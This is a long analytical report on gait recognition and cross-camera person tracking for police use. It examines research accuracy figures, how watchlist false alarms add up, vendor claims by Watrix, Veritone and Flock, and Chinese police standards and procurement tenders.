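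Accuracy also depends on the segmentation program, which cuts out the silhouettes. Sayera and colleagues compared four such programs. For people in coats on CASIA-B, DeepGaitV2 scored 75.4% with the best program and 48.2% with the worst. For normal walks, the scores ranged from 88.8% to 97.8%. Accuracy also fell when a network trained on one program's silhouettes was given another's. An accuracy figure therefore applies to a particular combination of programs and may not hold if one of them changes. A police force that replaced its segmentation software might have to retrain the recogniser and process its gallery again.

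Training the network SwinGait on damaged video raised its accuracy on damaged clips of normal walks from 66.4% to 76.3%, but lowered its accuracy on clean clips of people in coats from 62.1% to 46.1%. A second method, which trained a copy of the network to reproduce the original's embeddings, produced smaller changes, to 71.3% on the damaged clips and 57.0% on the clean ones. When Sayera and colleagues damaged the gallery as well, most kinds of damage lowered accuracy more. This is a concern for police galleries built from surveillance footage rather than controlled enrolment.

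### Recognition at long range

*GaitFace* directly tests recognition at a distance, one of the main arguments for gait. Researchers at the Idiap Research Institute in Switzerland recorded 70 volunteers in two sessions several weeks apart. The gallery held one normal walk by each person from the first session, and all the probes came from the second. None of the four gait networks had trained on this footage.

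The best average for normal walks was 26.8% from a third-floor camera and 28.7% from the ground. Guessing would give 1.4%, so the networks extracted some information, but far too little to identify a person. A different jacket lowered the scores by only three to five points. Distance, unfamiliar cameras and the weeks between sessions had apparently already caused most of the loss in accuracy.

The accuracy of face recognition on the same volunteers depended on the lens. At 100 metres without zoom, the average face was 18 by 22 pixels, and from the third floor the face systems did little better than chance. With an optical zoom, they missed fewer than 2% of true matches at a false match rate of 1%, which means wrongly accepting one in a hundred pairs of different people. A better lens therefore helped far more than gait recognition did. But the volunteers had stopped and faced the camera,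 which a suspect may not do.

The largest long-range programme is BRIAR, run by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community. *Person Recognition in Aerial Surveillance* (2025) describes BRIAR's aim as recognising people from 300 metres or more, through turbulent air, or from watchtowers and drones. Liu, Chimitt and colleagues (2025), in *Person Recognition at Altitude and Range*, tested a system called FarSight on BRIAR recordings from up to 1,000 metres. FarSight combines face, gait and body shape, and its gait component, BigGait, works from colour video. The volunteers had enrolled indoors, with good images from several angles.

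Unlike most gait research, this work includes open-set results. The test used 424 people and two galleries. Each gallery held about 210 of those people and about 670 others who appeared in none of the probes. In the closed-set test, Liu and colleagues counted how often the right person was among the 20 closest gallery entries. In the open-set test, they set the matching threshold so that only 1% of searches for people outside the gallery would return a match. They then counted how many people the system missed even though they were in the gallery.

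| Evidence used | Face visible: right person in top 20 | Face visible: missed in open-set search | Face unusable: right person in top 20 | Face unusable: missed in open-set search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face | 80.0% | 57.1% | 42.9% | 82.5% |
| Gait | 93.2% | 75.9% | 90.6% | 78.3% |
| Body shape | 82.9% | 83.1% | 79.1% | 86.6% |
| All combined | 95.5% | 44.9% | 91.0% | 69.3% |

When the face was visible, gait recognition was more accurate than face recognition in the closed-set test but less accurate in the open-set test. A watchlist search is open-set, so someone who relied only on the closed-set results would choose the wrong method for it. When the face was not visible, gait was more useful, but even the combined system missed more than two-thirds of the people it should have found.

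These are hard conditions, and a camera 15 metres from a station entrance should do better. The technology is also improving. The gait component of the previous FarSight, which Liu and colleagues presented in 2024, missed 96.7% of people in the open-set test with faces visible. But progress is slower on open-set searches, which include people outside the gallery, than on closed-set rankings. In a separate test on part of the data, training the gait component with simulated searches for people outside the gallery reduced the misses from 79.7% to 77.4%, while the closed-set score stayed at 98.7%.

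### Sex, age, ethnicity and the passage of time

GREW provides some evidence on sex and age. Guo and colleagues found that SPOSGait recognised women more often than men in most age groups, and that accuracy was fairly steady across five groups from under 16 to over 60. They suggest that women's clothes and hairstyles vary more, which makes their silhouettes easier to tell apart. If so, the advantage may not hold when women are matched against footage from another day. These are also closed-set results, so they show who the network recognises correctly but not who it would wrongly flag, and wrong flags matter more to a passer-by.

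*AttriBE* (2026) counts 887 men and 1,190 women in the BRIAR images it analyses, so researchers could compare error rates for men and women at long range. FarSight's main results do not report these rates separately.

There is little evidence on whether accuracy varies with ethnicity. *Trait of Gait* (2019), a survey of the field, lists ethnic differences among the least explored questions and notes that the CASIA datasets consist of Chinese people, while another early dataset is largely American. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the place and time of filming biased GREW by race and dress. *GaitFace* records skin colour, but most of its volunteers have lighter skin. A silhouette doesn't show skin colour, but the program that extracts it works from colour video and could make more mistakes with some people than with others. Most people in GREW wear short sleeves and long trousers, so a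 program trained on it could also be worse at recognising someone in a sari or a long robe.

GREW labels sex, age, clothing and carried items, and *GaitFace* labels age, sex and skin colour. Neither labels disability, so accuracy scores on them cannot show whether a system works equally well for someone with a limp, a walking stick or a condition that changes their walk from day to day. An unusual walk could make a person easier to recognise, but it could also lead a system to confuse people with the same impairment.

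The test sets also cover short periods. GREW spans one day, Wang and colleagues' recordings a month and MEVID 73 days. A police gallery may be several years old, and the people in it may since have gained weight, injured a knee or simply aged. The OU-LP Age dataset has 63,846 people of different ages but only one clip of each, so it cannot show how an individual's walk changes. The low scores in *GaitFace* and MEVID are consistent with some loss of accuracy over weeks and months, but they do not isolate the effect of time because clothes and camera angles changed as well.

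### The effect of gallery size

Each additional person in the gallery is another chance for a stranger to look more like the probe than the right person does. Suppose that each wrong entry beats the right one with a probability of 0.0001, independently of the others. With N entries, one of which is right, the expected accuracy is

Rank-1 = (1 − 0.0001)^(N−1).

This gives 99.5% for 50 entries, about 67% for 4,000 and almost zero for a million. The system is equally good at comparing two walks in all three cases.

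Guo and colleagues measured how accuracy changes as the GREW gallery grows. SPOSGait scored 83.2% with 1,000 people in the gallery, 79.9% with 2,000 and 74.8% with 6,000. After they added 233,857 clips of other people, it scored 68.6%. If errors were independent, accuracy would fall much faster, from 83.2% among 1,000 people to about 33% among 6,000 and almost zero in the full gallery.

The formula fails because errors are not spread evenly. A clear side view may match the right person better than any stranger in a huge gallery, while footage of a half-hidden walker may match dozens of strangers better, even in a small gallery. The added clips may also have been easy to reject, since they average about 41 frames, against about 158 in the main test. The formula therefore shows the direction of the effect but greatly overstates its size, at least for closed-set searches of footage from a single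 day.

In an open-set search, gallery size also affects false alarms. In one-to-one comparisons with faces visible, FarSight's gait component accepted 66.3% of true pairs at a false match rate of 0.1%. At that rate, a stranger compared with a gallery of 883 people has 883 chances of an accidental match. If those chances were independent, the probability of at least one match would be 1 − 0.999^883, or about 59%. To reduce it to 1%, operators need a much stricter threshold, which also rejects many true matches. That is why the component, which misses about a third of true pairs in one-to-one comparisons, misses three-quarters of wanted people in a search.

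### What a watchlist would produce

The share of alerts that are correct depends on the number of wanted people in the crowd as well as on the error rates. Suppose 100,000 people walk through a station in a day and 10 of them are on a watchlist. Suppose also that the system detects 80% of wanted people and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. It finds 8 of the 10, but it also flags about 100 of the other 99,990. Only 8 of the roughly 108 alerts are correct, or about 7%.

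Those error rates are better than the ones Liu and colleagues measured. The next table applies FarSight's open-set results, measured with faces visible, to the same crowd. It assumes a watchlist about as long as the BRIAR gallery.

| System | Wanted people found (of 10) | Other people flagged | Share of alerts that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed: 80% found, 0.1% falsely flagged | 8 | 100 | 7% |
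| FarSight, all evidence combined | 5.5 | 1,000 | 0.5% |
| FarSight, gait alone | 2.4 | 1,000 | 0.2% |

A shorter watchlist or closer cameras would reduce the false alarms. Officers could also check each alert before stopping anyone, but this is harder with gait than with faces because most people have little practice at comparing two strangers' walks. This calculation requires the detection rate, the false alarm rate and an estimate of how many wanted people will pass the camera, so a single accuracy figure, such as the 94% or 96% that Watrix has claimed, is not enough.

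The same system can be far more useful in a narrower search. Suppose investigators know a suspect was one of 200 people who left a building within ten minutes, and have a recording of the suspect's walk. At the assumed error rates, they would expect 0.8 correct matches and 0.2 false ones, so about 80% of matches would be right. The difference comes entirely from what the investigators already knew about where the suspect had been.

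## Following people across cameras without using faces

Cross-camera tracking relies heavily on knowing where a person has just been. A search of all the cameras in a city for someone in a dark jacket might return thousands of people, but only a few of them would be within a two-minute walk of the last sighting. Many systems therefore combine appearance with place and time. They work best over minutes or hours, while people are still wearing the same clothes.

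### From single sightings to a route

Detection and tracking software first turns each camera's footage into short tracks, each lasting as long as one person stays in view. The system then links tracks from different cameras. *Beyond the Survey* (2026), a study of object tracking, describes this as a common procedure for cameras whose views do not overlap. Working with whole tracks also lets the software repair mistakes within one view, such as counting someone who walks behind a pillar as a new person when they reappear.

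To compare tracks, the system converts images of each person into embeddings, as a gait recognition system does with silhouettes. The images are in colour, so they show clothes, bags and hair as well as build. The system that Fauzan, Doan and colleagues (2026) examine in *Separating Protocol Effects from Spatio-Temporal Evidence in Person Re-Identification Re-Ranking* produces an embedding of 2,048 numbers for each image. It measures the similarity of two embeddings by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.

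Fauzan and colleagues then adjust the similarity for place and time. From labelled footage, they count how often two sightings belong to the same person for each pair of cameras and each range of time gaps. The adjusted score is

score = s + w · log(P(x | same person) / P(x)).

Here s is the visual similarity, and x is a combination of cameras and time gap. P(x | same person) is how common that combination is among pairs of sightings of one person, and P(x) is how common it is among all pairs. The weight w controls how much place and time count.

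For example, suppose a woman in a grey coat walks out of one camera's view, and w is 0.03, a typical value in these tests. The closest visual match has a similarity of 0.62 but comes from a much later recording, so its logarithm is about −1.5. Another candidate has a similarity of 0.58 but passed a neighbouring camera 20 seconds later, so its logarithm is about 3.2. Adding w times the logarithm to each similarity gives 0.62 − 0.045 = 0.575 and 0.58 + 0.096 = 0.676, so the second candidate now ranks first.

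The test used Market-1501, a dataset from six cameras on a Chinese university campus. Matching by appearance alone ranked the right person first in 94.3% of searches, and adding place and time raised this to 97.6%. The improvement disappeared when Fauzan and colleagues shuffled the time stamps, so it came from information about when people walked past. They also report 98.4% with an extra rule that gives a lower rank to images from the camera where the search began. That rule exploits the test's scoring, which never counts a match from the same camera, and uses no information about how people move.

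Using place and time can also produce wrong matches. In one search, the adjustment moved a stranger who passed another camera 600 frames after the wanted person (24 seconds, at 25 frames per second) ahead of the right match. Fauzan and colleagues write that the adjustment "ranks plausibility, not identity". Such errors were rare. The full system replaced a correct first result with a wrong one in 0.1% of searches and corrected a wrong one in 4.2%. But the adjustment slightly worsened the rankings for people who appeared elsewhere only in other recordings, so it is of little use for finding someone who comes back much later. Its time gaps also came from the same cameras in the same session. A police force would need to label footage from its own network or estimate walking times from a map.

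*Detection Is Not the Finish Line* (2026) describes a system with two stricter, fixed limits. Two tracks cannot belong to the same person if they exist at the same moment, or if linking them would require the person to move impossibly fast. The work addresses the problem of broken tracks. The detector behind the winning entry in the 2026 AI City Challenge, an annual computer-vision contest, split each person's path into a median of eight fragments, and half of the gaps between fragments were too long for a live tracker to bridge.

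The accuracy of live tracking also varies widely between buildings. *Online Multi-Camera 3D Tracking via ID Prediction over Recurrent Sparse Queries* (2026) reports that one tracker scored 45.9, 7.2 and 14.4 out of 100 in three warehouse scenes. These are HOTA scores, which combine how well a system detects its targets with how well it keeps their identities apart.

Systems that locate people in three dimensions usually need to know each camera's position and lens properties. Engineers traditionally measure these by hand, for example by filming a printed chessboard pattern. *Calibration-Free 3D Multi-Camera People Tracking for Indoor Environment* (2026) notes that this manual step limits wider use, and that newer models can estimate the geometry from the images. Police who collect footage from residents' phones and doorbells are unlikely to be able to measure every camera, so they would have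 to rely on such estimates or match people by appearance.

### How errors add up

A route is correct only if every link in it is correct. If each link is correct with probability p, independently of the others, a route with n links is correct with probability pⁿ. For five links at 90% each, that is 0.9⁵, or about 59%.

| Chance that each link is right | 3 links | 5 links | 10 links |
|---|---|---|---|
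| 98% | 94% | 90% | 82% |
| 90% | 73% | 59% | 35% |
| 75% | 42% | 24% | 6% |

Real errors are not independent, because someone in a bright yellow coat is easier to follow past every camera than someone in a plain black jacket. The chance of a correct route therefore varies widely around the figures in the table. Rank-1 accuracy is also a poor input for this calculation because it comes from closed-set tests, where the person sought is always among the candidates. On a street, that person may have gone indoors before reaching the next camera.

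The damage from a wrong link depends on how the software searches. If it always looks for the person in the latest sighting, one mistake can switch the rest of the route to somebody else. A system might follow a burglar in a black jacket from a shop, confuse him with another man at the third camera and then follow that man home. The later links would all correctly match the second man, but the route would lead the police to the wrong house. Comparing each new sighting with the original image prevents this, but the software must then match images with bigger differences in light and camera angle.

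### Same clothes and changed clothes

Re-identification is now very accurate on some tests in which people wear the same clothes throughout. *Thinking Before Matching* (2026) reports 96.5% Rank-1 accuracy on Market-1501 and 86.8% on MSMT17, a larger dataset from 15 indoor and outdoor cameras. Other systems score slightly higher on both.

Accuracy falls sharply when people change clothes. The table compares the methods in *Two-Stage Prompt Learning* (2026) and *MINER* (Nir, Strugo and Shamir, 2026) on three datasets. The PRCC dataset shows 221 people, each in two outfits, filmed by three cameras. LTCC shows 152 people in up to 14 outfits, and DeepChange shows 1,121 people filmed by 17 outdoor surveillance cameras. In a mixed test, some of the stored images of a person show the same clothes as the query image, and others may show different clothes.

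| Test (Rank-1 accuracy, %) | *Two-Stage Prompt Learning* | Nir and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| PRCC, same clothes | 100 | 100 |
| PRCC, changed clothes | 68.0 | 74.5 |
| LTCC, same clothes | 89.2 | – |
| LTCC, mixed | 81.3 | 93.8 |
| LTCC, changed clothes | 53.6 | 60.9 |
| DeepChange, mixed | 54.5 | 66.8 |

Even these figures overstate how well the systems would reconstruct a route, because rank-1 accuracy requires only that the top image in the list be correct, whereas an investigator wants every sighting. Mean average precision (mAP) measures how close to the top a system ranks all of the correct images. On LTCC with changed clothes, the system in *Two-Stage Prompt Learning* has an mAP of only 27.2%. It often finds one image of the person in another outfit but ranks many others far down the list.

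Nir and colleagues improved accuracy by choosing harder training examples. Their method groups people who look alike and shows each of them in outfits that differ as much as possible. On PRCC, accuracy rose from 67.1% with random examples to 73.6%. Most of the gain came from grouping lookalikes, which gave 72.0% without the contrasting outfits.

*Two-Stage Prompt Learning* describes a system in which the user specifies whether the person has changed clothes. The wrong setting lowers accuracy. In a version that used smaller images, accuracy on the PRCC dataset fell from 67.0% to 61.4% when the setting wrongly indicated that clothes had not changed. The user can also choose a neutral setting, which seems sensible when an investigator doesn't know whether a suspect changed clothes between two sightings.

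General-purpose AI models can now improve on the specialist systems. In *VLM-as-a-Judge for Person Re-Identification*, Dominguez-Dager, Cazorla and Lepetit (2026) tested this on footage of 22 people filmed by seven cameras in an office over seven months. Two specialist networks each proposed candidates. When their first choices differed, Qwen3.6-27B, a vision-language model (one that handles both images and text), ranked the candidates without any training for the task. Average Rank-1 accuracy rose from 51.4% for the better specialist to 64.4%. For sightings on different days, accuracy reached 46.9% in one test and 57.0% in another that used several cameras.

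In this test, when the two specialist programs picked the same person, they were right only 74.9% of the time. An investigator who treated such a match as confirmation would have had the wrong person in about a quarter of cases.

Some of this accuracy also comes from faces. One of the specialist networks uses the face whenever it is visible, and the office images are sharp enough to show facial detail. The scores therefore don't show how well the method would work on a masked or distant person. Overhead cameras are a better test because they don't show faces. In a 2026 competition with such cameras, Nir and colleagues' system scored 99.8% on colour images and 97.2% on depth images, which record distance instead of colour. People wore the same clothes throughout. The contest was "privacy-preserving", as the organisers called it, only in the sense that the cameras didn't record faces, since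 nearly everyone filmed could still be re-identified.

Accuracy also falls when a model is used on cameras it wasn't trained on. In *Person Re-ID in 2025*, Balasubramanian (2026), who works for the video analytics company MoiiAi, tested a strong model trained on MSMT17. Its mean average precision was 66.2% on other people from that dataset, 50.6% on Market-1501 and 38.6% on blurry footage from an underground station. It dropped to 13.9% on IUSReID, a dataset designed around modest attire. Balasubramanian attributes the difficulty of IUSReID to hidden bodies, changing light and unusual camera angles. Long, loose clothing could be another cause, because it hides a person's build and may give a model trained on other data fewer differences to use. If so, people who dress this way would be harder to follow and easier to confuse with each other.

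### Searching from a description

Investigators who have no picture of a person can search by description instead. With attribute search, software labels everyone in the footage from a fixed list, such as hair colour or type of bag, and the user filters by those labels. Free-text search takes a description in ordinary words. A model trained on captioned pictures places text and images in the same embedding space, so that "man with a red rucksack" is close to pictures of such men. The system then ranks the stored images by how close their embeddings are to that of the description.

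The best research systems are fairly accurate. *Harnessing Weak Pair Uncertainty for Text-based Person Search* (2026) reports that the first result was correct in 77.9% of searches on CUHK-PEDES, the oldest major test of this kind, and that a correct image was among the first ten results in 94.6%. *ROGLE* (2026) reports a correct first result in 76.9% of searches on the same test, but in 67.0% and 65.2% on two others.

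Police searches based on witness descriptions are probably less accurate than tests on research datasets. CUHK-PEDES contains 40,206 images of 13,003 people, and *Towards Robust Text-to-Image Person Retrieval* (2026) explains that each image has two descriptions written by annotators. The annotators could look at the picture, while a witness has only a memory of someone who may have run past. A vague description may also fit hundreds of people, so the software can match it correctly and still return the wrong person.

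A search system can handle vague descriptions by asking for more detail. *Interactive Person Retrieval with On-the-Fly Visual Feedback* (2026) describes a system that updates its ranking as the user answers questions and points out visual differences. *Refer-CityFlow and M3Track* (2026) describes a system that returns a whole route instead of single images. The user describes a target and names a camera and a time window. The system keeps only routes that pass that camera during that time, but places no such limit on the other cameras.

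Vision-language models can also explain their choices in words. In one example from *Thinking Before Matching*, a model rejected a match between two people in nearly identical clothes because it took one for an Asian woman and the other for an Asian man. So perceived sex and ethnicity can affect a comparison even if the search form has no field for them. In another example from the paper, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general model from 2025, treated a bicycle as evidence of identity. An officer may find a written explanation more convincing than a score alone, even if the match is wrong.

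### Veritone Track

Veritone's Track lets users search by attribute, though The Marshall Project (2025) reports that they cannot search by skin colour. Veritone added vehicle tracking in October 2024, according to Biometric Update's *Veritone Track updated to include AI-assisted vehicle tracking at scale*.

eDiscovery Today's *New Type of AI* (2025) reports that Track had 400 customers by May 2025, including state and local police departments and universities. Since the total includes universities, fewer than 400 police forces were using it. US attorneys at the Department of Justice began using Track for criminal investigations in August 2024, according to a copy of the original MIT Technology Review article in the AI Incident Database. In the same article, Veritone says that the Departments of Homeland Security and Defense use its wider set of AI tools, which includes face recognition. This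 does not establish that either department uses Track.

Veritone says that Track uses no biometrics and does not rely on personally identifiable information. But if Track compares people with embeddings, as research systems do, those embeddings may capture build and posture whether or not the search form lists them. The changed-clothes results show that networks can learn to match people who have changed outfits. Whether Track does this depends on its design and training data.

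The ACLU learned of Veritone's Track from MIT Technology Review and said it had not seen a case like it before. It objects to the tracking power the tool gives the police. Steelberg, Veritone's chief executive, says Track also helps when a face is hidden. Fast Feed's *How a new type of AI is helping police skirt facial recognition* reports that the developers also say it could clear suspects.

Following people across cameras could clear a suspect, for example by showing that they were across town during a robbery. But a false link could also give a guilty person an alibi, so this use needs the same accuracy as any other. It also leaves the ACLU's objection unanswered, because the software has to analyse everyone in the footage to find the person it clears, and a more accurate system would follow innocent people more effectively.

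### Flock's searches for people

Flock built its business on reading number plates, but police also use its cameras to look for people. 404 Media reviewed search records for *How Cops Use Flock to Track People, Not Cars* and found at least hundreds of searches for people across the United States. Officers used a free-text feature called FreeForm to look for a "heavy-set male with a black and white hat", a "person on skateboard" and people with particular tattoos. Some searches mentioned race or signs of a person's political affiliation.

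Track's fixed list can leave out skin colour, while a free-text box accepts anything an officer types that the company doesn't block. The records show what officers searched for, but not how often the software found the right person. In August 2025, Flock announced a broader natural-language tool, Flock Intelligence. According to Bloomberg Law's *Controversial Surveillance Startup Flock Adds AI to Police Tech* (2025), it returns a few dozen relevant images within seconds.

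Police use these searches for more than serious crime. *Flock Camera Logs Reveal Police Loitering Searches* (Corvin, 2026) reports on 1,200 logs in which police gave loitering as a label when they pulled footage of people in cars and on foot. Standing around is not an offence in many places, and the people who do it most include teenagers and homeless people.

WIRED also reconstructed a Flock search tool from code that the company sends to officers' browsers. According to AInauten's *This Is Flock’s AI Search Tool for Cops*, the tool's AI can monitor several cameras for anyone who fits a written description. TechRadar's *Flock's AI search tool for police officers has been reverse engineered* refers to an "AI-powered watch list". The code shows what the tool can do, but not how many agencies have it or how they use it. If officers set a standing alert for a man in a grey hoodie, any man wearing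 one would be a correct match. Such an alert carries more risk than a search of old footage, because officers may stop someone before anyone has checked the match carefully.

### OS Investigate

Flock long assured the public that its cameras could not "recognize, identify, or track individuals". In August 2026, WIRED reported that the company had built OS Investigate, a tool that finds people and vehicles by patterns of movement. The Next Web's *Flock built an AI tool that lets police search for people* summarises the investigation. WIRED reconstructed the tool from files that Flock exposed through its login pages. The files contained prewritten prompts, search forms and planned workflows, but not the model's underlying instructions or the checks on Flock's servers.

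Nineteen of the prompts that WIRED examined concern patterns, and 14 need no number plate, name or physical description. The officer supplies a place, a period and a behaviour. One prompt lists the vehicles that cameras recorded most often in a neighbourhood over the past 14 days, to find likely witnesses. Another finds vehicles that visited at least three shops in three days. The tool can then connect a plate with names, addresses, relatives, phone numbers and online accounts.

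OS Investigate mainly searches vehicle movements, so it is not a gait or re-identification system. It finds people through the records it links to their cars, including police case files, arrest records, emergency call logs and commercial identity databases. Some prompts start with people instead, such as one to map the homes of everyone arrested more than twice in two years and produce a detailed "workup" on three of them.

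A pattern found by the shop prompt may prove little. If 2,000 cars in a town visit three shops within three days and five of them belong to shoplifters, at most one result in 400 is useful. Chad Marlow, an ACLU attorney, told WIRED that officers could use the tool to go fishing for crimes. He also warned that a request to "find me criminal patterns" would give different results from a question about whether any exist. The witness prompt is easier to defend because it looks for possible witnesses rather than suspects. But both prompts produce a list of names from ordinary driving, and an officer can't tell from the list alone whether to treat someone as a witness or a suspect.

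Flock did not dispute the features that WIRED described. Its spokesperson, Paris Lewbel, said the company was still developing OS Investigate with a small group of law-enforcement partners and might change it before any wider release. Lewbel also said the tool was separate from Flock's plate-reading product. That distinction is fair as a description of what most customers had at the time, but it is less reassuring about the data, because the tool's pattern searches use vehicle scans from Flock's cameras.

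Flock announced new safeguards on 13 August 2026. It cut the default period for keeping data to seven days, added automatic lockouts for unusual activity and said that by the end of the year officers would have to attach case codes to searches. The measures address misuse of plate readers by law-enforcement officials. The Washington Post reported that at least 50 officials had been accused or charged, and that 46 of the cases involved Flock's cameras. Some officers had allegedly stalked former partners.

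With the shorter default retention period, an OS Investigate prompt covering the past 14 days would find only seven days of records, though agencies may be able to change the default. Case codes would have less effect. They help supervisors catch an officer who looks up a former partner, but an officer investigating a real burglary could attach that case's code to a search that collects records on hundreds of uninvolved drivers. The ACLU argued in October 2025 that police audit logs are not an effective check on surveillance.

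### Evidence from outside the laboratory

Neither Veritone nor Flock appears to have published an independent test of how often its searches find the right person. The research scores do not measure this either, because they come from other software and other cameras. A useful test would need to use footage from police cameras, include searches for people who never appear in it, and report wrong matches as well as correct ones.

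Flock publishes a searchable collection of more than 3,000 cases in which police used its technology to locate suspects, recover vehicles or find missing people, as described in *From missing children to homicide suspects* (Roebuck, 2026). The cases are evidence that the technology can help, but they cannot provide an error rate because a collection of solved cases leaves out searches that found nothing or led to the wrong person. They also do not show how many of the cases police would have solved anyway.

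In July 2026, the journalist AJ Dellinger reported that Flock cameras got the plate wrong 71% of the time in one California city, in an article that the Institute for Justice, a public-interest law firm, includes in its news list. The figure probably describes alerts rather than every plate the cameras read, since most plates are not on any watchlist and a small share of misreadings can produce most of the alerts. Searches for people could have the same problem, and a person in a black jacket is much harder to tell from other people than one number plate is from another.

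## Which states use gait recognition, and what is documented

Chinese police have tested gait recognition and helped to write standards for it, but public documents do not show how many forces use it or how often it finds the right person. The most widely repeated claims date from 2018 and 2019 and come from Watrix, which sells the technology, so newer police standards are better evidence. Outside China, the clearest reports of police use are of a pilot in Japan and one arrest in India.

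A police tender is more reliable evidence than a company's claims, because the force is about to spend money on what it describes, while the company has an interest in making its product sound widely used. An official standard shows how a ministry expects its forces to work. Neither a tender nor a standard proves that a system is accurate. Court files or independent tests of deployed systems could, but the claims about police use rest on weaker evidence.

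| Country | What is documented | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| China | Police trials in three cities by early 2019 | Vendor statement |
| China | National police standard for recording people's gait, in force since 2025 | Official document |
| Japan | Police pilot since 2013 | News report from 2018 |
| India | One arrest in October 2026 after analysis of a man's walk | News report of a police account |
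| Britain | Experts comparing walks by eye | Official code of practice |
| United States | Government-funded research | Published research |

### What Watrix claimed

Watrix grew out of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, a state research institution. Its chief executive, Huang Yongzhen, was a researcher there until he left in 2016 to co-found the company. Huang said in an interview for the South China Morning Post's *Chinese police test gait-recognition technology from AI start-up Watrix* that a DARPA study had first inspired the research.

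In November 2018, an Associated Press article carried by the Taipei Times (2018) reported that police were already using gait recognition on the streets of Beijing and Shanghai, but it cited no police force. A photo caption in the Inquirer's *Chinese 'gait recognition' tech IDs people by how they walk* (2018) repeats the claim but also says that Watrix "hopes to begin selling" such software. Both could be true if the police were trying the software before buying it. A few months later, Huang told the South China Morning Post that police in Beijing, Shanghai and Chongqing had run trials, and that Watrix was helping them track suspects from a robbery scene. Watrix is the only source for the Chongqing trials, and may be the only source for police use in the other two cities.

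The Associated Press also reported that security officials in Xinjiang, where Muslims live under intense surveillance, had expressed interest in the software, though that is not evidence that they bought it.

In 2018, the software could not identify people in real time. Users uploaded a video, and the program took about ten minutes to search an hour of footage. By early 2019, according to Huang, a second version could analyse live camera feeds across a very large city. This would be a big advance in a few months, and again the vendor is the only source for the claim.

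Huang said the system had a range of 50 metres. He had given the same figure while still an associate researcher at the academy, according to Biometric Update's *Chinese researchers reveal advances in gait recognition*. None of these reports gives the system's accuracy at that distance.

Watrix claimed 94% accuracy in 2018. Huang conceded this was worse than face recognition but called it good enough for commercial use. In 2019, he said accuracy exceeded 96% "at the laboratory level". The reports omit how many people took part in the tests, whether they changed clothes, whether they were all already in the gallery, and how often the system matched strangers. Figures this high are common in easy indoor tests with few people.

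Huang also said that limping or hunching would not fool the software, because it analyses the whole body. This is plausible, given how much a person's proportions reveal, but Watrix offered no test results to support it.

Some of these claims changed as other outlets repeated them. Martin wrote in *Chinese cities roll out gait-recognition technology, alarming human rights campaigners* that police had used gait recognition to spot jaywalkers, but the Associated Press had said this only of face recognition. Biometric Update's *Chinese police using Watrix gait biometrics as company plans major funding round* turned Huang's estimate of 300,000 wanted criminals in China into a database of 30,000. Many articles about Chinese gait recognition may therefore rest on one or two interviews with Huang.

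### Chinese police standards since 2022

China's first national standard for gait data appeared in 2022. Watrix and more than 20 other organisations spent almost two years drafting it, according to *Research on Standardization of Security of Gait Recognition Data* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2023). Two of the article's six contributors work for Watrix and three for police bodies in Shandong and Zhongshan. Li, Liu and colleagues write that organisations collect gait data indiscriminately and misuse it, and that ordinary surveillance cameras make it cheap to identify and track people, but they name no cases and give no figures. Watrix sells gait recognition, so it has little reason to invent misuse, although it benefits from a standard it helped to write.

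Stronger evidence of police use comes from the Ministry of Public Security's *Forensic sciences* (2024), a standard for recording gait that took effect on 1 May 2025. It covers police recordings of people who cooperate, as someone in custody might. It also refers to a specification for filming people involved in criminal cases, which suggests that the ministry expects officers to record suspects' gait during that filming. These recordings would give the police a reference set of gaits linked to names.

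The drafters included the ministry's criminal investigation bureau and forensic centre, the police forces of Hangzhou, Guiyang and Bijie, and Watrix's Jiangsu company. Huang is a named contributor. The standard shows that official interest continued after the trials Huang described, but because it is a recommendation, it does not show how many forces record gait.

The Beijing Administration for Market Regulation's draft standard *Gait retrieval technical requirements for public video and image* covers searching footage by gait. The city's police proposed it and wrote it with Watrix and another company. The draft is undated but cites the 2022 national standard. It is unclear whether Beijing adopted the draft, so it is evidence of what the police wanted rather than of what they use.

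The draft calls for a gait database drawn mainly from networked surveillance cameras, which would presumably include ordinary passers-by. It requires a system to compare one walk with 10 million records within three seconds. It also sets minimum levels of accuracy:

| People in the database | Right person ranked first | Right person in the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 80% | 85% |
| 1,000,000 | 70% | 75% |

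All of these figures are well below the 94% that Watrix advertised in 2018, which supports the suspicion that the company used a much smaller test. The requirements are still demanding, since both first-place figures exceed the research result for the full GREW gallery.

The accuracy rules have two weaknesses. They do not specify the clothing, lighting or camera angles for the test, although the draft elsewhere requires the software to cope with changes in all three. They also set no limit on false matches, which matter most when the wanted person is not in the database.

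An appendix describes how such a system could reconstruct a person's route. The system starts from a known time and place and searches nearby cameras. It adds good matches to its samples of the person's walk, then searches again around the newest location. Once the local search finds nothing new, it searches all the cameras. The extra samples should help it recognise the person from new angles. But if it adds a stranger's walk by mistake, later searches will look for the stranger too, much as one wrong link can divert cross-camera tracking.

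The draft would have the police keep video for at least 90 days, and it recommends keeping gait features permanently. Someone who merely walked past a camera could therefore stay searchable long after the police deleted the footage.

### What Chinese police sought to buy in 2026

Three police tenders from 2026 are for ways of identifying people other than by gait. In the most detailed, *许昌市公安局视频侦查装备采购项目* (2026), the Xuchang Public Security Bureau in Henan province sought video investigation equipment for up to 2.6 million yuan. The specification covers faces, bodies, vehicles and searches by written description. It even lists floral and checked clothing, but it does not mention gait.

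The Xuchang system would nevertheless do much of what Watrix promised. It must match images of a person from the front with images from behind, daytime images with night-time ones, and a person on a bicycle with the same person on foot. Gait recognition cannot make that last match because a cyclist isn't walking. The force wants the system to search 10 million stored body images in an average of one second or less.

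The system would also keep a file of sightings for each unknown passer-by. It would work out where each person often appears, flag pairs who appear together at several cameras, and compare the files with a library of named people. A force with such a system can follow people whose faces are hidden and sometimes identify them later, so it has less reason to pay for gait recognition.

The other two tenders come from the Shanghai Public Security Bureau. In *智慧刑侦实战应用系统（2026 年运维项目）* (2026), the city's criminal investigators sought maintenance for software that includes face and iris matching. *浦东候机楼派出所商务合作执法区执法办案场所智能化改造(设备部分)* (2026) concerns equipment for an airport police station. It lists irises, fingerprints, palm prints and DNA as information to collect from people brought in.

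These tenders do not show that Chinese police have rejected gait recognition. There are only three, and two cover narrow tasks. A force could have bought gait software earlier or under another contract.

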